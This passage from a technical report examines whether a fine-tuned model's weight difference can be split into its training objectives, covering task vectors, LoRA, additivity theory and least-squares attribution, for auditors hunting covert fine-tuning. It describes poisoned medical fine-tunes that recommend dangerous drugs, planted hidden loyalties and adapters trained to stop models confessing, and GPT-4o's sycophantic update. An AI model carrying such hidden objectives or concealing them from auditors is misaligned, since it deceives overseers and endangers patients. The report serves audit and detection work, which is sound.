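# Splitting a fine-tuned model's weight changes into the training objectives behind them

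## What a weight difference is and what it would mean to split it

Companies that need a language model for a particular job usually take an existing model and train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. This is called fine-tuning. Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a general model for a hospital so that it answers medical questions, stays polite and, without the hospital's knowledge, favours one company's products. An auditor then receives one file containing the model before this training and another containing the model after it. The difference between the files contains every change the training made to the model. Can the auditor split that difference into three parts, one for each thing the supplier trained for?

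Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) created something close to this case in the laboratory. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, they fine-tuned models on patient notes paired with falsified answers that discouraged vaccination, recommended needless scans or added ibuprofen to the prescription whatever the patient's condition. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B, which anyone can download, recommended a dangerous drug combination for about 5% of patients after training on clean answers and about 95% after training on the falsified ones. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the change. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same drug bias scored 80.2% on a standard set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for its clean counterpart.

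### Weights, weight differences and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into probabilities for the next word. A fairly small model today has several billion of them. Written out in a fixed order they form one long list, a vector, with the symbol θ. Fine-tuning shifts these numbers, mostly by small amounts, and the weight difference is the new list minus the old one, entry by entry:

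Δ = θ(after) − θ(before)

The "before" model is the base model, even if its maker had already trained it to hold conversations.

Where the fine-tuning had only one purpose, the difference has a name of its own, the task vector, with the symbol τ. The term comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, for whom a task is a dataset together with a loss function, the score that training tries to lower. Adding a task vector to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. For the hospital's model one can imagine three task vectors, from three separate trainings that never took place, and hope that the real difference is a weighted sum of them:

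Δ ≈ a·τ(medicine) + b·τ(politeness) + c·τ(brand)

Splitting a weight difference by objective can fail in several ways. Training on all the objectives at once may not produce the sum of the changes that training on each one separately would have produced. Even if it does, the auditor has only the total, and infinitely many sets of changes add up to the same total. Any change the auditor does recover is a list of several billion numbers, with no label to identify the objective behind it.

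In many fine-tunes, the weight difference has a more compact form. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed leaving each original matrix W unchanged and training only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, which is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction takes about 131,000. This shared dimension, 16 here, is the rank of the adapter, and it caps the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the owner can merge BA into W permanently, or subtract it again to recover the original.

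Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, despite this restriction, adapters in its tests learned as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of this stage, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Even a rank-one adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million adjustable numbers, so a low rank does not mean few objectives. An auditor who finds that a weight difference has rank one knows that each matrix moved in a single direction, but does not yet know how many purposes shaped that direction. Adapters are easy to subtract, but that doesn't help the hospital much if the supplier trained all three purposes into one adapter, because subtracting it removes the medical training along with the bias.

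### Size, angle and the chance level

Nearly all work on weight differences uses two numbers. One is the norm, which measures size and is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Yang and colleagues used a different measure of size, the largest absolute values in the adapter matrices, and found that these tended to grow with the share of doctored answers in the training data. They also pointed out that without a clean model for comparison, nobody can tell whether one model's weights are unusually large.

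The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on the change's direction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, and the share of toxic text it produced rose from 4.8% to 57%. When they instead changed the original model's weights by a random vector of the same magnitude as the change from fine-tuning, the share stayed at 4.8%.

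The cosine similarity compares directions. For two vectors u and v it is their dot product (multiply matching entries, add up the results) divided by both norms:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors). Papers on fine-tuning often report that the task vectors of different tasks are "nearly orthogonal", and readers tend to infer that the tasks occupy separate parts of the model. Judging such a claim requires knowing what cosine two unrelated vectors would have.

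In high dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically very close to zero. If the vectors each have d random entries, independent and zero on average, their dot product is a sum of d terms with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, so the sum's typical size grows only with √d, while the product of the two norms grows with d. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives the derivation and its assumptions. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the geometric reason, which is that whichever point on a high-dimensional sphere is chosen as the north pole, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator.

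What counts as a small cosine depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Search systems often represent texts as vectors of 768 numbers. For vectors of that length, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) puts the standard deviation of the cosine at 0.036, so a value of 0.08 could easily be chance. For a model with 8 billion weights, the standard deviation is about 0.00001, and 0.08 is several thousand times that.

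Low-rank adapters have about the same chance level as full matrices of the same shape, even though they have far fewer adjustable numbers. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of two cosines, one between their column vectors and one between their row vectors. For random matrices, this product is typically as tiny as the cosine between full matrices of that shape. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured cosines below 0.0001 in absolute value between pairs of random rank-16 adapters. The task vectors of real specialist models had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 with one another, and task vectors taken at two points in a single training run had cosines of 0.78 to 0.81.

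Those specialists' weight differences are nearly orthogonal, since at a cosine of 0.08 less than 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, but they are still clearly related. Part of the overlap may have nothing to do with objectives, because two fine-tunes of one base model often share a chat format, an optimiser and a style of answer. Some of it does seem to depend on content, since among the image models that Ilharco and colleagues compared, the largest cosines were between similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits.

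### Objective, topic and behaviour

An objective, which this report has so far loosely called a "purpose", is what a part of the training rewards or imitates. It is distinct from the topic of the training data and from any single behaviour of the finished model. In practice the three differ, even in the hospital's model, where the brand data, brand objective and brand recommendations seem to match.

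A training objective can teach a model something that its training text doesn't contain. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to prefer the soft drink Fanta and trained a second model to match the first one's word probabilities on subjects unrelated to drinks. The second model picked up the preference, although the training text never mentioned Fanta.

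Training can change a model's behaviour in ways its objective does not specify. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) followed three openly documented models through their stages of training. In one stage, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. This stage moved the models' picks towards particular brands, such as Brooks over Nike for running shoes, by 11 to 24 percentage points. Hardly any of the data concerned brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of the pairs for requests for advice in the relevant product categories, and the better answer named the brand in question only three times. The search cannot exclude subtler associations in the data, but Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the AI models that judged which answers were better. In the one pipeline with a single judge, the picks did move towards the judge's own favourites, by 8 points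 with a wide margin of error.

In the two studies, models came to favour a brand through different objectives. One objective was an instruction to favour the brand, and the other was a general aim of giving answers that a judge would rate highly. If an auditor catches the hospital's model recommending one company's painkiller, either kind of objective could explain it. A third possibility is that the supplier trained the model to follow a prescribing guideline that happens to list that painkiller first.

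A single objective can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the odd fondness of the company's models for goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful, "Nerdy" style of conversation. That style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, the mentions rose in nearly the same proportion in conversations without the Nerdy setting, where the reward did not apply. Mentioning goblins would therefore belong on a list of this model's behaviours but not on a list of its objectives.

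### Three senses of a successful split

People who ask whether a weight difference can be split may want any of three things.

Someone may want to split the weight difference Δ itself into three vectors that add up to Δ, one for each objective. This alone is trivial, because three copies of Δ/3 add up to Δ, and so do the separate changes to the model's lower, middle and upper layers. The split is meaningful only with a further condition. The most natural one is that each vector should resemble the task vector that training on one objective separately would have produced.

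They may want a split of function, in which each part, added alone to the base model, must produce the behaviour of one objective and leave other behaviour unchanged. Adding only the brand part to the hospital's base model would make it promote the company's products without making it better at medicine or more polite.

Or they may want a description, a correct and complete list of what the training was for: medical answers, politeness, this company's products.

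A split can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The three equal thirds of Δ sum to it exactly, but each is just a scaled-down copy of the same mixture. A part can also have the right behaviour without the right weights, because very different weights can compute the same thing. Song and Zheng (2026) give the standard example in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. If the units inside a layer are shuffled and the connections rearranged to match, the network does exactly what it did before, though its list of weights may look entirely different. Fine-tunes of one base model mostly keep their units in place, as they note, so this particular problem is milder here, but it still means that weights can't in general be inferred from behaviour.

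Researchers can describe what training taught a model without splitting its weight changes. OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing outputs with and without the creatures and checking which reward signal scored those with creatures higher. Even a perfect split can leave it unclear what each part does. For the 56 test models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter to give each model its behaviour and a second to stop it from confessing, then added the two together. An auditor given both adapters separately would still have to work out what the first one does, which is hard when the behaviour is, say, a secret geopolitical loyalty that surfaces only in certain conversations. The adapters also don't separate the two objectives cleanly, because the second was trained on top of the first, on data that again included examples of the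 planted behaviour.

The functional sense also has a difficulty, because some behaviour may belong to no part. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If that is right, an auditor who added each change alone to the old model might never have seen the problem. An accurate account of such an update needs a term for the combined effect of the changes as well as one for each change.

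### Who wants the answer

Which sense matters depends on who is asking. Auditors of models that someone else trained most need the description. Yang and colleagues describe attackers who distribute altered weights for others to use, and name pharmaceutical companies among those who might profit. Talaei and colleagues consider a provider who trains a model on a client's behalf. In both cases the auditor may have no training data and no idea which topic to ask about. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) proposes a simpler service, which is to screen adapters when somebody uploads them to a public site. It separated adapters by training objective without error, using only their weights. That task is a choice between labels fixed in advance, which is much easier than writing the list for a model with several unknown objectives.

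Developers are better placed to trace a side effect because they have the data and the rewards and can train again with one ingredient left out, but they need to know which ingredient to suspect. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but its next model had begun training before the cause was found and showed the habit again.

A third group combines or undoes fine-tunes. Song and Zheng survey the widespread practice of merging, in which people build one model from the weights of several without further training. Ilharco and colleagues showed that subtracting a task vector can weaken the behaviour it carries. These users don't need a description of the weight difference. If the hospital subtracted something from its model, it would matter a great deal to patients whether the model kept its medical knowledge and gave sound, polite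 advice, but hardly at all whether anyone had correctly named what was removed.

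## Theory: when the updates of several objectives add up

After one step of the simplest kind of training, separate task vectors for medicine, politeness and the brand would add up exactly to the weight difference from training the hospital's model on all three at once. With more steps, the sum and the joint result drift apart, and some short algebra shows how fast and in which direction.

### The first step and the second

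Gradient descent, the simplest training method, computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves the weights a small way in the opposite direction. The step size η, also known as the learning rate, sets how far. Write θ₀ for the base model's weights, and g(A) and g(B) for the gradients of two losses, A and B, at θ₀. One step on A alone produces the task vector τ(A) = −η g(A), and one step on B alone produces τ(B) = −η g(B). Joint training lowers the combined loss A + B. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one joint step changes the weights by

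Δ = −η (g(A) + g(B)) = τ(A) + τ(B)

This holds for any network and any number of objectives, even conflicting ones, as Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. They also prove that multiplying the sum of the task vectors by a coefficient α, as people often do, gives the same update as one joint step of size αη.

At the second step, the runs compute their gradients in different places. The run on A alone stands where A's first step left it, while the joint run stands at a point that B's gradient has also shifted. How much this matters depends on the curvature of the loss, which is a matrix H of second derivatives (the Hessian). Moving the weights by a small vector v changes the gradient by about Hv. After two steps, the run on A alone has therefore moved by

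τ(A) ≈ −2η g(A) + η² H(A) g(A)

and the run on B by the same expression with B in place of A. The joint run has moved by

Δ ≈ −2η (g(A) + g(B)) + η² (H(A) + H(B)) (g(A) + g(B))

Subtracting the second from the sum of the separate runs leaves only the cross terms:

τ(A) + τ(B) − Δ ≈ −η² [H(A) g(B) + H(B) g(A)]

The gap consists of each objective's curvature multiplied by the other objective's gradient.

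For longer runs, Zhou and colleagues track how far each separate run differs from the joint one. Their Lemma 1 gives this difference as a term proportional to η, which accumulates the gaps between the joint gradient and the objective's own, minus η² times a curvature term s. When the task vectors are added, the terms proportional to η reproduce the joint update exactly, leaving −αη² times the sum of the curvature terms, plus terms of order η³. The last line of the proof has this minus sign, but the theorem as printed has a plus sign and no α. Crisostomi, a co-author of the paper, repeats the plus sign in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026).

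A model with a single weight θ, starting at 0, is enough to check the sign. Let loss A be ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and loss B be (3/2)(θ − 2)², which is lowest at θ = 2. Their curvatures are 1 and 3, and their gradients at the start are −1 and −6. With a step size of 0.1, the runs go as follows:

| Steps | A alone | B alone | Sum | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
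| 2 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.66 | 2.07 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.74 |
| At convergence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |

After two steps, the formula predicts a gap of −0.01 × (1 × (−6) + 3 × (−1)) = 0.09, which is the difference between the sum, 1.21, and the joint result, 1.12. With a plus sign instead of the leading minus, the formula would have predicted a sum of 1.03, below the joint result.

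Both losses push θ upwards, so adding their separate updates counts the shared movement twice. Joint training stops at θ = 1.75, where the two gradients cancel, but neither separate run depends on where the other stops. Adding their updates gives θ = 3, where loss A is 2, four times its value in the base model.

### What makes the gap grow

The number of cross terms in the gap grows with the number of steps k as k(k − 1)/2, which is 1 after two steps and 45 after ten. The size of the gap depends roughly on the step size times the number of steps, so smaller steps don't help if the run takes proportionally more of them. In the example, four steps of 0.05 bring the sum to 1.14 and the joint run to 1.03, a slightly wider gap than two steps of 0.1 produce.

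Scaling the sum by a coefficient can correct some of the error. Multiplying the converged sum by 7/12 gives exactly 1.75, but with one weight some coefficient always works, because any nonzero number is a multiple of any other. In a model with billions of weights, a coefficient for each objective can change the length of its task vector but not its direction. If joint training moves the weights in a direction outside the span of the separate task vectors, no choice of coefficients will reproduce that change.

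Updates don't necessarily add up when their task vectors are nearly orthogonal. Suppose two weights, x and y, both start at 0, loss A is ½(x − 1)² + ½y², and loss B is ½x² + ½(y − 1)². Training on A alone leads to (1, 0) and training on B alone to (0, 1), so the cosine between the task vectors is zero. Their sum is (1, 1), but joint training ends at (½, ½), because each loss also rises when the weights move in the other's direction. Without the terms ½y² in A and ½x² in B, each loss would be flat along the other's path, and the sum would match the joint run at every step. Whether the updates add up therefore depends on whether training on one objective moves the weights in directions to which the other's loss is sensitive.

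### How far real training resembles the theorem

The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size. Each step uses the entire dataset, so one epoch, or pass through the data, is a single step. In practice, developers compute each step from a small random batch, and one epoch may contain thousands of steps. The exact equality therefore doesn't cover even the first epoch of an ordinary fine-tune.

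Most developers also use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. The equality then fails from the first step, when Adam moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. In the one-weight example, A alone would move θ by 0.1, B alone would move it by 0.1, and the joint run would also move it by 0.1, half the sum of the separate moves. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not strictly apply to Adam but argue that the intuition still holds if Adam is treated as approximate gradient descent. According to Crisostomi, random batches, momentum and adaptive step sizes all break the cancellations in the proof, and extending the result to them is an open problem. The paper's explicit upper bound on the gap is also limited to plain feed-forward networks, which excludes the transformers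 used in today's language models.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the idea carries over on seven image-classification benchmarks. On most of them, the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Models merged after one epoch of training each performed about as well as models merged after full training. If later epochs mostly continue in the direction of the first, a finished task vector is roughly a scaled-up early gradient, and the early gradients of different objectives add up.

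Crisostomi describes the cosine evidence somewhat differently, as a comparison between the first epoch's update and the cumulative update so far. By that description, the cosine is above 0.8 after two epochs and stays above 0.6 through the tenth. Some of this similarity is automatic, because the cumulative update includes the first epoch's. If each epoch added an equally long step at right angles to all earlier ones, the cosine would still be 0.71 after two epochs but only 0.32 after ten, so the value at ten epochs is more informative.

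Even a perfectly straight path would not prove that updates add. In the one-weight example, every run can only move along a single line, yet the sum still ends at 3 instead of 1.75. The cosines show that each task vector points in a similar direction to its own early gradient. They don't show how far joint training would have gone or whether the other objectives would have changed its direction.

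### Outputs that add

Someone who merges models may not care whether the sum of the task vectors matches the weights from joint training, provided the merged model behaves as if each part were doing its own job. This is additivity of function, and the usual starting point is to replace the network with a straight-line approximation around the base model:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x, and ∇f is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is the linearised model, also called the model in its tangent space. In a linearised model, adding two task vectors changes each output by exactly the sum of the changes each causes alone.

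Training is not additive just because the model is linear in its weights, since the loss can still be curved. The one-weight model above is linear if its output is θ, yet its separate updates do not add up to the joint update.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether linearity explains why adding task vectors works. Earlier researchers had proposed that fine-tuning changes a large model so little that a linear approximation stays accurate. The team fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on eight image-classification tasks and inserted the resulting task vectors into the linearised model. If the proposal were right, accuracy should have changed little. In the smallest version of CLIP, the average accuracy after adding all eight vectors fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the non-linear part of the network had contributed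 to the original accuracy. When they instead fine-tuned the linearised model itself, the sum reached 76.5%, better than with ordinary fine-tuning, though this advantage shrank in larger models.

Theory gives some reason to expect language models to be closer to linear as they grow. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that a network with attention layers, fine-tuned from pre-trained weights, approaches its linearised version as its layers widen. The error is at most of order one over the square root of the width, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the width roughly halves the bound. But the proof relies on gradient descent with a step size that shrinks as the network widens, and on a non-standard scaling inside the attention layers. It also doesn't establish how wide a real model would have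 to be for the linearised version to be a good approximation.

### Weight disentanglement

Since linearity could not explain the results with CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different property, weight disentanglement. Suppose task A has the set of inputs D(A) and task B has D(B), with no input in common. The model is disentangled if, for all coefficients a and b in some range, the output f(x; θ₀ + a·τ(A) + b·τ(B)) equals

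- f(x; θ₀ + a·τ(A)) when x is in D(A),
- f(x; θ₀ + b·τ(B)) when x is in D(B),
- f(x; θ₀) for every other x.

Equivalently, a disentangled network is a sum of functions, one per task, each of which is zero outside its own task's inputs. These functions can be arbitrarily non-linear. Disentanglement does not guarantee good performance, since a model can be fully disentangled and still perform badly on every task.

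The definition requires that tasks have no inputs in common, so it fits tasks that differ in topic much better than objectives in the sense used here. Classifying photographs of cars and classifying handwritten digits easily meet this requirement, but most of what the hospital's auditor cares about does not. For example, a patient's question about back pain calls for medical knowledge and politeness, and is also an opportunity to recommend the company's painkiller, so all three objectives act on the same input. For such objectives, we can require only the weaker property of the linearised model, that the changes in output add.

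To measure departures from the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the disentanglement error

ξ(a, b) = E over D(A) of dist[f(x; θ₀ + a·τ(A)), f(x; θ₀ + a·τ(A) + b·τ(B))] + E over D(B) of dist[f(x; θ₀ + b·τ(B)), f(x; θ₀ + a·τ(A) + b·τ(B))]

where E is an average and dist is 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 if they agree. If adding τ(B) changes the label for 5% of A's images, and adding τ(A) changes it for 8% of B's, the error is 0.13. The maximum is 2. In CLIP the error was small near the base model and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1, which fits the common finding that the best coefficient is below 1.

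An auditor would need the separate task vectors to compute ξ, but doesn't have them. ξ also covers only inputs from the two tasks, so it would miss a side effect that appears on other inputs. And because ξ is an average, a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a thousand would barely change it.

Pre-training evidently organises a model's weights so that changes for one kind of input have little effect on how it handles other kinds. This disentanglement is not a general feature of neural networks. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment from random weights instead of CLIP's, training the smallest model on each task separately still gave an average accuracy of 48.5%. Adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, practically the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

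### Why a linear model can still be entangled

In a linearised model, task A's vector changes the output on an input x from task B by τ(A) · ∇f(x; θ₀). This can be nonzero, so tasks can still interfere in a linear model. For example, suppose a model has two weights and its output is their dot product with the input. If A's only input is (1, 0) and B's only input is (1, 1), gradient descent that raises the output for A by 1 produces τ(A) = (1, 0), which also raises the output for B by 1.

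Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, turn this observation into a condition. A linearised model is disentangled on the two tasks' inputs if

τ(A) · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for all x in D(B), and τ(B) · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for all x in D(A)

The measure of how far a pair of tasks falls short, τJp, is the average of the squared sizes of these two products, where J stands for the Jacobian, the table of output gradients. Across pairs of the eight image tasks, the merged model retained less of its accuracy when τJp was higher, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84 depending on model size.

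The measure also works as a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss. While training on one task, Yoshida and colleagues penalise weight changes that would alter the linearised model's outputs on the other tasks' inputs. This requires examples of those inputs but not the correct answers. With the penalty, the unscaled sum of eight task vectors in the smallest CLIP model retained 97.2% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 61.7% for linearised training without it. A developer who doesn't yet know the later tasks can penalise interference with only the earlier ones, which worked nearly as well.

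Needing inputs from every other task is awkward if, say, different companies own the data. But the squared product τJp, averaged over a set of inputs, can be written as τᵀGτ, where the curvature matrix G summarises the gradients on those inputs, so anyone who has G no longer needs the data. For a model with billions of weights, G is far too large to store. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates it using pairs of much smaller matrices. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) computes the curvature once, on a large and varied stand-in dataset. The hope is that a task vector that doesn't change outputs on that dataset will also not interfere with tasks that nobody has specified yet.

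### Orthogonal columns

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, look for the source of disentanglement inside the network. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and prove that a linearised model is disentangled for two tasks that rely on entirely different features. The guarantee does not hold if the tasks share any feature, which they concede is common in practice.

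They also argue that if features are separate, the columns of the pre-trained matrices should be at right angles, and they find that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence, because the angles between random vectors of 768 numbers, the width of that model, would also cluster there.

Their regulariser, OrthoReg, works on the update ΔW to each matrix and adds the penalty

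‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of the update have length one and are mutually orthogonal. It needs no data from other tasks, and no linearised training. The link to disentanglement is looser than for τJp, however, because the penalty constrains the columns within one update and not the angle between two updates. Two tasks with identical updates could both have a penalty of zero and a cosine of 1. The proof relies on a statistical argument that such coincidences are unlikely, and on the assumption that a task vector points roughly along the output gradients of its own task.

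In Liu and colleagues' experiments, OrthoReg made the task vectors more orthogonal and the merged models more accurate. In the largest CLIP model, adding it to ordinary fine-tuning raised merged accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2% and the share of the separate models' accuracy retained after merging from 89% to 100%. The separate models' accuracy must therefore have fallen from roughly 94% to 88%, which accounts for some of the apparent gain in separability.

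These penalties act during training, so they can make future models easier to combine and perhaps to decompose. They don't help an auditor who has only one finished weight difference. Yoshida and colleagues repaired an existing pair of linearised task vectors with about a hundred extra training steps, but they already had the two vectors separately. A supplier with something to hide also has no reason to apply such a penalty.

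### Which objectives should add

In theory, the sum of separate task vectors should be close to the joint update, and each vector should mainly affect its own task, when training is short and gentle and the tasks are unrelated. Short, gentle training keeps the weights close to the base model, where the gradients have hardly changed and the linear approximation is most accurate. When the tasks are unrelated, each task's updates mostly avoid the directions that matter to the others.

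After long training on overlapping objectives, the sum of the task vectors should approximate joint training poorly, even when the objectives agree. If the medical and politeness data both train the model to answer in full sentences, the model learns this once in joint training, but the sum of the two task vectors contains it twice. When the objectives conflict, the sum can miss the compromise entirely. For example, if the one-weight model has a loss A with curvature 1 and its minimum at 2, and a loss B with curvature 3 and its minimum at −2, the converged task vectors cancel and their sum leaves the base model unchanged. Joint training instead moves the weight to −1, closer to the minimum of B, because B has the greater curvature.

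The hospital's three objectives overlap heavily, because politeness affects nearly every answer and the brand objective acts on the same prescriptions as the medical one. Unless the supplier trained very briefly, the auditor has little theoretical reason to expect the weight difference to equal the sum of three separate task vectors. Theory can't predict how large the discrepancy will be for a real language model trained with Adam. Measuring it requires training the same model on the objectives together and on each one separately.

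## Theory: when a sum of updates can be taken apart again

Even if the hospital's weight difference Δ is exactly the sum of three task vectors, for medicine, politeness and the brand, the auditor can't work out the three vectors from Δ alone. Adding any vector to the medical part and subtracting it from the brand part leaves the sum unchanged. For a model with d weights, the auditor has d equations, one per weight, but 3d unknowns, so two of the three vectors could be anything.

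People who merge models face this problem when they want to recover one of the original specialists. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) derives a formula for doing so when the merged model is the base model plus scaled task vectors. The formula includes a correction that depends on all the other specialists, so the proposed method has to learn that correction for each task. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) proposes storing a set of basis directions and each task's coefficients instead of only a sum, so that a user can rebuild the separate updates.

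### Known candidates

An auditor who suspects particular objectives can train the base model on each one separately and use the results as reference updates, that is, weight differences whose training is known. The remaining question is how much of each candidate Δ contains. Least squares answers it by choosing the shares c₁, c₂ and so on that minimise

‖Δ − c₁τ₁ − c₂τ₂ − …‖²

The best shares c solve Gc = p, where G is the table of dot products between the candidates and p lists each candidate's dot product with Δ. With three candidates, G is 3-by-3, however many weights the model has. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same table to compress large collections of task vectors, because once the table has been computed, the optimisation no longer needs the full vectors.

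It is tempting to skip the equation and use the inner products in p directly as shares. This works only if the candidates are orthogonal. Take two candidates of length one with a cosine of 0.8, and a model trained only on the first, so that Δ = τ₁. The inner products with Δ are 1 and 0.8, which makes it look as if the supplier had trained for both objectives. Solving the equation corrects this:

c₁ = (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 1

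c₂ = (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.36 = 0

The 0.36 is 1 − 0.8², the fraction of each candidate's squared length that is orthogonal to the other. Dividing by it amplifies random error in Δ. If that error is equally large in every direction, the variance of the error in each share is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times what it would be with orthogonal candidates. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor is about 50.

The errors in the two shares also tend to have opposite signs. If the error variance of one share with orthogonal candidates is set to 1, the sum of the two shares has a variance of 1.1 and their difference has a variance of 10. Both would be 2 with orthogonal candidates. The auditor can therefore measure the combined amount of the two objectives in the model fairly well, but can measure only poorly how that amount divides between them.

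Random error hardly matters in a real model, though. With billions of weights, a random vector is almost orthogonal to every candidate, so even a variance 50 times larger would be harmless. Systematic errors are more serious, and they can come from an objective the auditor didn't think of.

If a missing objective contributed the vector m, the estimated shares shift by G⁻¹q, where q lists the inner products of m with the candidates. If m is orthogonal to every candidate, the estimates don't change. Otherwise, least squares attributes part of m to the wrong objectives. Suppose the hospital's model contains τ₁ from the example plus a missing vector of length one, whose inner products with the two candidates are 0.5 and 0.1. The correct shares are 1 and 0, but the estimates are about 2.2 and −0.8. An auditor might conclude that the supplier had trained the model heavily on the first objective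 and against the second.

The residual, which is Δ minus the fitted sum, gives some warning that an objective is missing from the list of candidates. In this example it has a length of 0.71, so the candidates don't explain everything. But a large residual could also come from the cross terms of joint training, or from a supplier who used a different optimiser or data order than the auditor did. A small residual doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. If the missing vector is a combination of the candidates, it changes their shares and leaves no residual. An exact combination is unlikely to occur by accident in billions of dimensions, but an unlisted objective such as courteous medical advice could come close when medicine and politeness are both on the list.

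An objective's share thus always depends on which candidate objectives are listed. If the auditor in the first example had listed only the second candidate, least squares would give that candidate a share of 0.8 instead of 0. Methods that look for what several task vectors have in common depend similarly on which vectors are included, and *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) explicitly defines "shared knowledge" relative to the pool of available task vectors.

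Similarity between candidates may be a smaller problem in practice than the 0.8 example suggests. The specialist models described earlier had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 with one another. With fifty candidates whose pairwise cosines were all 0.1, the error variance would rise by only 9%. However, even when pairwise cosines are low, one candidate can be close to a combination of several others. *EigenLoRAx* (2025) reports that adapters for quite different tasks share a low-dimensional subspace. If there are more candidates than dimensions in the subspace that contains them, G has no inverse, and many different sets of shares fit equally well.

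### One model and no candidates

Without reference updates, the auditor has to attempt blind splitting. A LoRA adapter looks promising for this, since its correction to each matrix is a product BA, and a product of rank 16 is a sum of sixteen rank-one parts, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. But for any invertible 16-by-16 matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

The factors BR and R⁻¹A produce exactly the same model as B and A, but for almost every R they divide the correction into a different set of sixteen parts. The model's behaviour therefore gives no basis for choosing among these divisions.

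Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) show in *W2T* that the ambiguity causes problems in practice. They trained classifiers to predict, from an adapter's weights alone, what kind of data had produced it. On image-generation adapters trained on celebrity faces, three networks that read the raw factors scored between 49% and 61% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. After they converted every adapter to a standard form, the score was 89.6%. A network designed to be unaffected by the choice of R scored 89.5% on the raw factors, so the information was already present in them.

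The standard form is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u vectors have length one and are mutually orthogonal, as are the v vectors, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. The result depends only on the product BA. It is unique except for signs, which can flip in u and v together, and ties between singular values.

This makes adapters comparable, but it doesn't make each part an objective. SVD produces orthogonal parts whether or not the training did. Suppose each of two objectives contributes a symmetric rank-one update of strength 1, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8). Written as matrices with rows separated by semicolons, their sum is

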